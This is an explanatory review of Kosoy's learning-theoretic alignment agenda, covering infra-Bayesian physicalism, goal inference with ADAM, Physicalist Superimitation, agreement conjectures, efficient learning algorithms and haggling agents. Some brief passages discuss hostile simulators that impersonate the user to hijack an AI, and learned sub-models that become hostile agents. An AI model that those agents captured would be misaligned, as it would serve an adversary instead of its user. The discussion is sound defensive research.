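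The post attributes the problem to infra-Bayesianism in general, provided that each extra copy of a harm matters less than the one before. Kosoy replied that the problem arises only if the agent also accepts that anything at all could be simulated somewhere. IBP included this assumption because it gives the theory good mathematical properties. Her reply seems right, because a hypothesis that excluded hidden torture would block the calculation, but the original IBP had no way to exclude hidden torture.

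Kosoy and Appel considered several possible responses, including that humans are not perfect physicalists, that the formalism is wrong, and that we should accept the strange conclusion. They also argued that an AI with this flaw might do little harm in practice. It would go wrong if it had to choose between the destruction of everything and something even worse, or if it created separate worlds, some of them bad, which it would usually have no reason to do. This is not very reassuring, and they acknowledged that they could have overlooked other failures.

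Kosoy later proposed a solution, a "conservative" bridge transform, which Ogren's article develops. It keeps, roughly, only the possibilities in which the universe runs no more computations than the hypothesis requires. An agent can then conclude that a program isn't running, and can count running it as a loss. When planning, the agent could even avoid simulating a suffering person in detail and rely on rougher reasoning instead.

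New information should only narrow down the possibilities, as it did under the old transform, but under the new, conservative transform it can add one that the agent had excluded. If a program has two possible results, and the agent knows nothing about the result or its connection to physics, the conservative transform implies that the program is not running. If the agent then becomes certain that the result is 1, the transform implies that the program *is* running.

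In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered a cruder version of this solution and rejected it for the same reason, expecting it to interfere with learning. It is still unclear whether it does. As of Ogren's article, physicalist agents had no regret bounds, or even a settled definition of regret. The proposal removes the ethical objection but may lose the learning guarantees that the agenda needs.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

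An AI that pursues its user's goals must first find out what they are. Kosoy wants to infer them from the user's policy, which specifies what the user would do in every situation. But any policy is optimal for the goal of following exactly that policy. By this standard, even a rock counts as a perfect agent whose goal is to lie where it is. According to Kosoy, Armstrong and Mindermann used this kind of reasoning to argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal goals.

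She replies that the rock's supposed goal is contrived, and that we can measure how contrived a goal is. Her Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM) gives a policy π a score for how agent-like it is. One of several closely related versions is

A(π) = max over U and M of [ −log₂ P(π′ does at least as well as π) − K(U, M) ].

Here U is a candidate utility function. M is the programming language in which the agent measures the simplicity of hypotheses, and this fixes its prior. The policy π′ is drawn at random, with more weight on simple policies, and "as well" is measured by expected utility under U and that prior. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that produces both U and M.

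The first term is large if a random policy would rarely pursue U as well as π does. The second term subtracts the description length of the goal and the prior. A high score therefore requires a goal that is hard to achieve and fairly simple to state.

Suppose a chess-playing policy takes 1,000 bits to write down. Stating the goal of winning at chess, together with a suitable prior, takes 200 bits. A random policy has a 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ chance of playing as well, so this interpretation scores 900 − 200 = 700. The contrived goal of doing exactly what the policy does takes about 1,000 bits to state, because it contains the whole policy. The chance of drawing that policy at random is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so this goal scores about 1,000 − 1,000 = 0.

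The comparison depends heavily on the random draw favoring simple policies. If each policy were instead chosen by 5,000 coin flips, the chance of matching every flip would be 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. The contrived goal would then score 4,000 and could easily beat the natural one.

AIXI's score is infinite, while a computable policy can score at most about its own length in bits. Legg and Hutter's earlier measure of intelligence takes the reward as given, so we can't use it to infer what an agent wants.

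Ruling out one contrived goal does not show that the highest-scoring goal is the right one, or that only one goal fits. Kosoy tried to settle uniqueness in the easiest case, where we know the agent's prior and the agent follows AIXI's policy exactly. She conjectured that if AIXI has the same policy under two computable utility functions, those functions are locally equivalent, meaning that they differ only in scale and zero point among histories that share a long enough beginning. The conjecture is false as stated, though Kosoy thinks other versions might be true.

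This failure does not affect the penalty for contrived goals, or the result that changing the language used to measure complexity shifts an ADAM score by at most a constant. But neither shows that behaviour determines a goal, even for an ideal agent. Inferring a goal from behaviour is harder still for a person, whose choices are far from ideal.

### Physicalist Superimitation step by step

Physicalist Superimitation (PSI) combines the bridge transform with ADAM. "Superimitation" means taking another agent's policy and pursuing the same goals much better than that agent does. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that an AI can presumably infer a goal exactly only from a perfect agent, which nobody can improve on. If the agent is imperfect, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the gains from pursuing it better. The AI therefore needs some other advantage, such as better sensors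 or, preferably, the ability to run computations that the user can't.

The simplest version of the protocol has four steps:

1. Find the agents. For each hypothesis about the universe, the bridge transform works out which computations are running, and ADAM determines which of them are agents. In principle, this also settles where a person ends and the environment begins, for instance at the muscles or at the surface of the brain.
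2. Identify the user. The AI starts up in a room with one person, who reads its output on a terminal while a camera films them. The person and the AI affect each other quickly and directly, unlike the AI and any other agent. If a hypothesis contains no such user, or more than one, the AI discards it.
3. Infer the user's utility function. The AI considers only the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what they want. Because the theory treats an agent as a program, the earlier user still has a complete policy, including responses to situations that never arose.
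4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility. The AI averages over its hypotheses according to their prior weights, and judges the outcome in each one by the goals of the user it found there.

The second step replaced a step from PreDCA in which the AI searched for agents that could have prevented its creation and then filtered them. Kosoy also suggests refining the fourth step by having the possible users bargain over the policy, with the outcome of the simple version as their fallback.

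These steps specify what the AI should optimise but don't provide an algorithm, and Kosoy describes the whole protocol as informal. The second step depends on choices that nobody has made precise, such as the ADAM score above which something counts as an agent. If that threshold is too low, the AI might superimitate something other than the user.

### What an alignment proof would have to show

Kosoy's criterion for alignment is that an AI should maximise E_B[U], the expected value of the user's utility function U under the user's own beliefs B. The AI can still end up knowing far more than the user, because B is only its starting point, from which it can gather much more evidence and reason further.

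The choice of B is meant to exclude cases like Kappa's. An AI with the right goals could still cause a catastrophe if it started from a prior that made it believe in Mu's simulation. Kosoy connects this with inner alignment, the problem of preventing a learning algorithm from producing models that are themselves hostile agents. She considers PSI the only protocol with a plausible account of how to solve that problem.

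A proof would depend on her Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, which is also informal. The conjecture is that two IBP agents in the same universe will reach similar conclusions if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

The conjecture fails for Cartesian agents. If Alice is much more influential than Bob, someone in another universe has more reason to simulate her, so she should give more credence than Bob to being in a simulation. But if both are IBP agents and Alice watches Bob closely, anyone who simulates her experience must simulate Bob too. Bob then expects to be in the same simulation, so both should find the simulation hypothesis about equally plausible. The same reasoning would apply to the AI and its user.

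A simulator might try to save effort by using a crude copy of the user that fools the AI but that the user wouldn't recognise as themselves. Kosoy replies that the copy would have to be good enough for the AI not to notice any difference, and that the protocol could accept crude copies as users if necessary. Another difficulty is that the user's prior may differ from the one engineers give the AI. Evidence would eventually remove the difference if every mistake were reversible, but in an environment with traps the AI could do irreparable damage first.

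The conjecture is also of little use unless humans resemble IBP agents, and Kosoy says it is unclear whether they do. The conservative transform removes one of the main reasons to doubt that a human could be an IBP agent, but it doesn't provide positive evidence that humans are. As an alternative, Kosoy has considered an AI that privileges the user's point of view the way AIXI privileges its own, but in 2023 she had only a rough sketch of it.

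### Objections to the protocol

According to the November 2022 critique of PreDCA, the bridge transform doesn't really detect which computations are running. For example, one program might search for a contradiction in a mathematical theory while another tries to show the theory is consistent. If we know how their results are related, a universe that runs only the first program also contains information about the result of the second, so the transform might treat both as running.

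The critic then gave a more worrying example, a room in which a computer searches for a contradiction and shocks a person if it finds one. The person's scream carries the same information as the result of a plain search, so an AI might mistake the search for a suffering human. Kosoy replied that a real person involves many other computations, including everything they do before and after the shock, and that a plain search contains no information about the results of those. This is a good answer for people, but it relies on the theory detecting information about results, so two programs with equivalent outputs count as the same even if they work differently inside.

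The critic also doubted that any procedure could filter out every simulation hypothesis a hostile agent might devise. For example, the agent could alter small details of the simulated world to make itself look more like the user than the real user does. Kosoy answered that the simulation must reproduce everything the AI sees, including its quick exchanges with the user. The real user therefore still qualifies, and if the simulator qualifies too, the AI discards the hypothesis. She also pointed out that cryptographic protocols can resist an enormous variety of attacks. Those protocols rest on proofs, however, and PSI so far has only an informal argument.

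Another concern in the critique was that PSI would permanently shape the future according to one formal interpretation of one user's preferences, biases included. Kosoy does not consider such lock-in a meaningful problem, because if the user wants later generations to decide for themselves, that wish is part of the utility function. Her answer works only if the AI infers that wish correctly. An error would be especially serious because PSI has the AI act directly on the inferred goal, and Kosoy is pessimistic about designs that rely on an AI accepting correction.

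Many people object more fundamentally that humans have no utility function. Behavioural economists have documented many inconsistent choices, although Kosoy suspects much of this research doesn't replicate. She also notes that people tend to change their behaviour when they learn it is irrational. To her, this suggests that the inconsistencies come from limited information, limited computation or noise rather than from the preferences themselves.

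She also argues that anyone who calls an AI "aligned" or "safe" already assumes that people have reasonably well-defined values. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without difficulty even though it has no exact definition, because nobody can say precisely which particles belong to the sun. If a person is better described as several agents with different goals, she would extend the theory, or hope that those agents cooperate closely enough to act as one.

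The comparison shows that an approximate concept can be useful, but astronomers know that every sensible way of drawing the sun's boundary gives nearly the same centre. Kosoy would similarly need to show that every reasonable way of modelling a person as an agent gives nearly the same utility function. The uniqueness conjecture, which proved false, was an attempt at such a result for ideal agents. Nobody has precisely stated such a result for humans.

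## Limited computation, other agents, and what the scholars contributed

Nobody could run Physicalist Superimitation as stated, because it has to evaluate whole universes and the computations in them. A practical agent must learn and plan with limited time and memory, and it must cope with other agents as capable as itself. Kosoy and her scholars have worked on both problems, with firmer results on the first.

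### A language for hypotheses

One way to make AIXI more practical is to limit the running time of the programs it considers. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, this typically gives an agent that a computer could run in principle but that is still far too slow. Efficient algorithms exist for environments with few states, but a short list of states can't describe the real world. These algorithms also require an environment without traps, and most don't give more weight to simple hypotheses.

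Part of the problem is that the number of states is a poor measure of complexity. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads symbols one at a time. To check whether the 30th symbol from the end of a binary string is a 1, it has to remember the last 30 symbols, so it needs 2³⁰ states, or more than a billion, even though the rule fits on one line. A learning algorithm whose running time grows with the number of states would take too long to learn this simple rule.

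String machines are a language for building automata from small parts. Each machine is a diagram in which boxes stand for operations and wires carry information between them. The diagram's size is a better guide to how hard the automaton is to describe.

Ali Cataltepe studied how long such machines take to run. Kosoy mentored this work in MATS 5.0, the winter 2023–24 cohort, according to the online version of *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (2024). In the paper, Cataltepe and Kosoy sort diagrams into nested levels of complexity, then prove basic results about the running time and expressive power of deterministic machines with finitely many states.

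A string machine can also build another string machine while it runs, which gives it more memory than a fixed automaton. But it can grow too fast this way, since a machine that doubled in size at every step would have more than a trillion parts after 40 steps. Cataltepe and Kosoy prove that the running time stays polynomial under certain conditions. These results cover only running a hypothesis, and an agent must also find a good hypothesis and plan with it. In February 2025, Kosoy still listed string machines among the topics she wanted new researchers to take up.

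### An efficient learner for a simple problem

Kosoy has since found efficient algorithms for a more limited task, predicting the next symbol of a sequence. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) measures a sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest straight-line program, a list of rules that each build a longer string out of shorter ones. The Fibonacci word, for example, is built from the strings 0 and 01 by repeatedly joining the last two strings, which gives 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. About 30 such rules produce a string of more than two million symbols.

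Her algorithm cuts the sequence into phrases, each of which is either a new symbol or the longest possible copy of something earlier. Within a phrase, it finds every earlier place where the phrase so far occurred, and each of these places votes for the symbol that came next there. When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the voters were wrong, and they drop out. In a sequence of n symbols, this can happen at most log₂ n times per phrase. With one more possible mistake at the start of each phrase, m phrases give

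number of mistakes ≤ m(1 + log₂ n).

The first million symbols of the Fibonacci word form 29 phrases, so the algorithm makes at most about 600 mistakes on them. It stores only the compressed phrases and counts the votes without decompressing the phrases, which keeps memory use and running time low.

Kosoy regards the gap between theory and practical algorithms as the most serious criticism of her agenda. In her post announcing *Stringological sequence prediction I*, she wrote that the agenda's earlier models were either very simple or impossible to compute. At the least, she expects the new work to produce toy agents more realistic than AIXI. It might also help explain why deep learning generalises, and her most ambitious hope is a practical way to build AI without deep learning.

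That last hope is very distant. The algorithm exploits repetition, and the theory covers only sequences in which each symbol is fully determined. When a reader asked how well the algorithm predicts text, Kosoy replied that she had not tried it, and that any decent text predictor would probably have to model randomness.

### Predictions with more than one answer

Many regularities only narrow down what happens next. A car at rest may stay where it is or pull away, depending on the driver, but it can't reach motorway speed within a tenth of a second. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, lets both hypotheses and predictions be sets of possible answers. If h\*(x) is the set that the true hypothesis allows in situation x, α is the learner's prediction and y is the actual outcome, the prediction succeeds when

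y ∈ α ⊆ h\*(x).

The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if its prediction leaves out the actual outcome, and an underconfidence mistake if the prediction includes an outcome that the true hypothesis rules out.

To see why this is difficult, imagine an endless row of light bulbs, one of which is stuck on. The others may be on or off at any time. In each round somebody points to a bulb and the learner predicts its state. Predicting "on or off" is too cautious for the stuck bulb, but the learner never discovers this mistake because it only sees that the bulb is on.

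A sensible strategy for N rounds is to predict "on or off" until a bulb has been on √N times without ever being off, then switch to "on". Underconfidence mistakes occur only at the stuck bulb, so there are at most √N of them. Each overconfidence mistake rules out a bulb that took √N rounds to test, so there are at most √N of those too. The total is at most 2√N, or 2,000 mistakes in a million rounds. No fixed strategy can do much better, since an adversary can leave each bulb on until the learner predicts "on", then turn it off and move to the next one. If the learner waits √N rounds before predicting "on", the bulb may be the stuck one, in which case the learner has made √N underconfidence mistakes.

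The paper contains a finite version of this example. With 1,000 bulbs, the learner may have to make 999 mistakes, whereas an ordinary learner with 1,000 single-valued hypotheses never has to make more than 9.

Kosoy proves that every hypothesis class falls into one of three groups, in which the best possible number of mistakes, up to logarithmic factors, stays constant, grows as √N or grows as N. Ordinary online learning has only the first and last of these rates. All three occur in "apple tasting", where a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it, and she shows how to translate apple-tasting problems into hers. The classification is based on mistakes rather than computing time, and it assumes that some hypothesis in the class is true. This assumption is weaker than usual because a hypothesis can leave much of the world unspecified.

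### Agents that learn by running programs

An agent with limited time is also uncertain about mathematics, since it can't finish every calculation relevant to a decision. Kosoy's metacognitive agents learn about computations by running programs, much as other agents learn about their surroundings by acting. Such an agent might learn that a quick approximation usually picks the same plan as a calculation it has no time to finish.

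In her funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy suggested that this theory could explain symbolic reasoning and how agents avoid traps, and could give a formal account of self-improvement. The connection with traps is promising because an agent can sometimes calculate that a cliff is dangerous without walking off it. But this is still mostly a plan. In her 2026 post on *Stringological sequence prediction I*, she plans a version of the new results for reinforcement learning, followed by metacognitive agents and then physicalist agents. She wrote that completing these steps would arguably solve inner alignment. So far, she has published only the first step, for deterministic sequences.

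### Haggling between learners

Two agents that learn about each other face the grain-of-truth problem, in which neither has a hypothesis that fully describes the other. Infra-Bayesian agents may be able to avoid it, since their hypotheses only have to describe part of the other agent's behaviour. Hanna Gabor's *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024) develops a draft by Kosoy into a proposal for how such agents could come to cooperate. Gabor wrote it under Kosoy's guidance during a MATS scholarship, probably in the winter 2023–24 cohort, judging by its date.

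Her main example is the prisoner's dilemma, played over and over. Each player cooperates or defects. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent follows the same procedure:

1. Discard the hypotheses that conflict with what has happened so far.
2. Among the remaining hypotheses, find those that promise the highest reward.
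3. Choose one of these at random, according to the prior.
4. Work out the best policy if that hypothesis is true.
5. Follow this policy until the hypothesis fails, then go back to step 1.

A hypothesis is a small machine that lists which moves the other player might make in each state. The weakest one allows any move at any time, so it can never fail. It guarantees a payoff of 1 per round to an agent that always defects.

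Both agents start with the ambitious hypothesis that the other player always cooperates. If it were true, a defector would earn 3 per round, so both defect and the hypothesis fails at once. They might next try the hypothesis that the other player tolerates a defection every second round, which would let them average 2.5. They can't both earn that much, because their combined payoff is never more than 4 per round. Once each demands only 2, steady cooperation can satisfy both.

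The agents must still start cooperating at compatible times. Gabor's agents have "password" hypotheses, which say that the other player will cooperate once the agent has made a particular series of moves. Suppose Alice tries the password CD (cooperate, then defect) while Bob tries CCD. Alice finishes after two rounds and expects Bob to cooperate in the third, but he is still entering his password and defects. Alice's hypothesis fails, and she switches to the password CC. Bob has now finished his password, so both players cooperate from the fourth round on. Neither hypothesis fails again, and both players earn 2 per round indefinitely.

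Gabor gives a rough argument that agents will usually find a match. There are more than a million passwords of length 20. Gabor models the timing of two agents as a random walk over about 40,000 combinations, assuming that hypotheses have about 20 states and that an agent chooses a password hypothesis at least one time in ten. The agents' timing should therefore coincide before they run out of passwords, provided the passwords vary enough in length.

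The outcome also depends on how similar the agents are. If Alice has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses than Bob, she may settle for letting him exploit her in a quarter of the rounds, which gives her 1.5 on average and him 2.25. This is still Pareto-optimal, meaning neither can do better without the other doing worse. But if Alice lowers her demands much faster than Bob, she will probably fall back on the weakest hypothesis and defect forever, in which case both get only 1.

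What *Infra-Bayesian haggling* proves is more modest. If some hypothesis in the agent's finite class is true, a sufficiently patient agent earns almost as much as that hypothesis guarantees. The shortfall per round is at most

(1 − γ) · 3|H|N²R,

where γ is the discount factor (how much the agent values each round compared with the one before), |H| is the number of hypotheses, N is the largest number of states in any of them and R is the largest difference between rewards. With 1,000 hypotheses of up to 10 states, the bound ensures a shortfall below 0.1 in this game only if the agent plans about nine million rounds ahead.

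Against another learner, only the weakest hypothesis is sure to be true, so the theorem alone guarantees a payoff of just 1 per round. The argument for cooperation depends on conjectures and requires every hypothesis to be "resettable", meaning that the agent can always return to the starting state. This excludes an opponent who never forgives a defection. The model also doesn't allow hypotheses about random behaviour.

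Three players can do worse. In one of Gabor's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie could earn 3, 3 and 1. But if they lower their demands at a similar rate, Alice and Bob reach a deal that gives them 2 each and Charlie nothing, and the bargaining stops.

In her later review of *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, Kosoy called this kind of outcome a "haggling equilibrium". She thinks it could be an important step because the usual theory of repeated games allows a great many outcomes, both efficient and wasteful. She acknowledged that similar ideas had appeared in earlier work on "aspiration-based" learning, and that there was not yet even a rigorous conjecture about when agents converge to such an equilibrium.

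### Quantum mechanics, hidden rewards and exercises

Gergely Szűcs used quantum mechanics as a test of infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP). In the Copenhagen interpretation, a measurement "collapses" a quantum system into one result, and the Born rule gives the probability of each result. In the many-worlds interpretation, all the results occur, which makes it hard to say what the probabilities mean. IBP is meant to determine which computations the universe runs, so it should bear on which versions of an observer exist.

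In *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the agent consists of a policy and a memory tape, and it evolves together with its environment under quantum mechanics, without collapse. The Born rule gives the probabilities for each measurable quantity, but Szűcs assumes nothing about how different quantities are correlated. He then applies the bridge transform to find which histories of observations some copy of the agent experiences.

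The result resembles many-worlds in that several copies can exist at once, and its probabilities match the Copenhagen ones only approximately. The highest probability that no copy experiences any history in a given set is close to 0 if the set is very likely under the Born rule, and close to 1 if it is very unlikely. For long-run decisions in environments without traps, the best achievable losses also agree asymptotically.

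Because the original IBP can never rule out an extra copy of the agent somewhere, Szűcs states the theorem in terms of histories that don't occur. Kosoy later called the work a milestone, since she had not known in advance whether IBP would pass the test, but noted that somebody must recheck the result for the non-monotonic version. The theorem is good evidence that IBP can handle a difficult physical theory, but it does not bear directly on whether an AI could infer a person's values.

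Szűcs also worked on hidden rewards, but does not appear to have published the results. The problem goes back to Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), which considers an agent that can't observe its reward directly but can estimate it through experiments, sometimes at a cost. For instance, an agent that wants fewer people to have malaria might have to pay for a survey to learn how well it is doing.

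The quantum mechanics article credits Kosoy with the original question, several core ideas and mentorship, but does not say whether Szűcs was a MATS scholar at the time.

Appel wrote *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (2022) to help readers work out the basic theory of infra-Bayesianism for themselves. The problems lead up to a theorem that connects two descriptions of a belief, one as a set of possible measures and the other as a rule that gives each bet its worst-case value. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen added definitions, proof sketches and commentary in a SERI project that summer. They were probably not Kosoy's scholars, since she had no known stream then. Viktoria Malyasova helped test the exercises. One reader warned that people who had never written proofs might get stuck, or believe they had proved something when they hadn't.

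### CORAL in 2026

Few of the scholars seem to have stayed with the agenda. In late 2023, Kosoy wrote that one member of her winter 2022 cohort, whom she did not name, held a long-term position working on it. But when she asked for money on the funding site Manifund, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) consisted only of herself and Appel. Its main topics were compositional learning, metacognitive agents and interactions between agents.

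Kosoy reported that the two had spent about $400,000 over the previous year. The money came from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery. She asked for money to hire a third researcher for about a year but raised none. In her 2026 paper on sequence prediction, she thanks two other organisations, Britain's AI Security Institute and the funder Coefficient Giving.

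Recruitment is a constraint as well as money. Kosoy wrote that interest in the mentorship programme she proposed in 2025 had been modest. Vinayak Pathak asked under the announcement which projects were available, and later co-authored the October 2026 bandit paper with her. She offered similar projects through the PIBBSS fellowship in summer 2026, with a possible paid fellowship at CORAL afterwards for exceptional participants. No publication from that summer's fellows had appeared by early December.

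AI systems could ease the shortage of researchers. GPT-6 Astra improved the main bound in the October paper, and Gemini and Claude had already written most of the sequence prediction paper apart from its introduction. Kosoy supplied that paper's algorithms and proof outlines, and the AI systems filled in many of the details. In both cases, the AI systems started with a precise problem and substantial notes. The central claims of Haggling and Physicalist Superimitation are still informal, so an AI prover does not yet have a similarly precise problem to work on. Turning these claims into exact conjectures requires the skill Kosoy has been looking for in her scholars, though AI systems may soon be able to help with that too.
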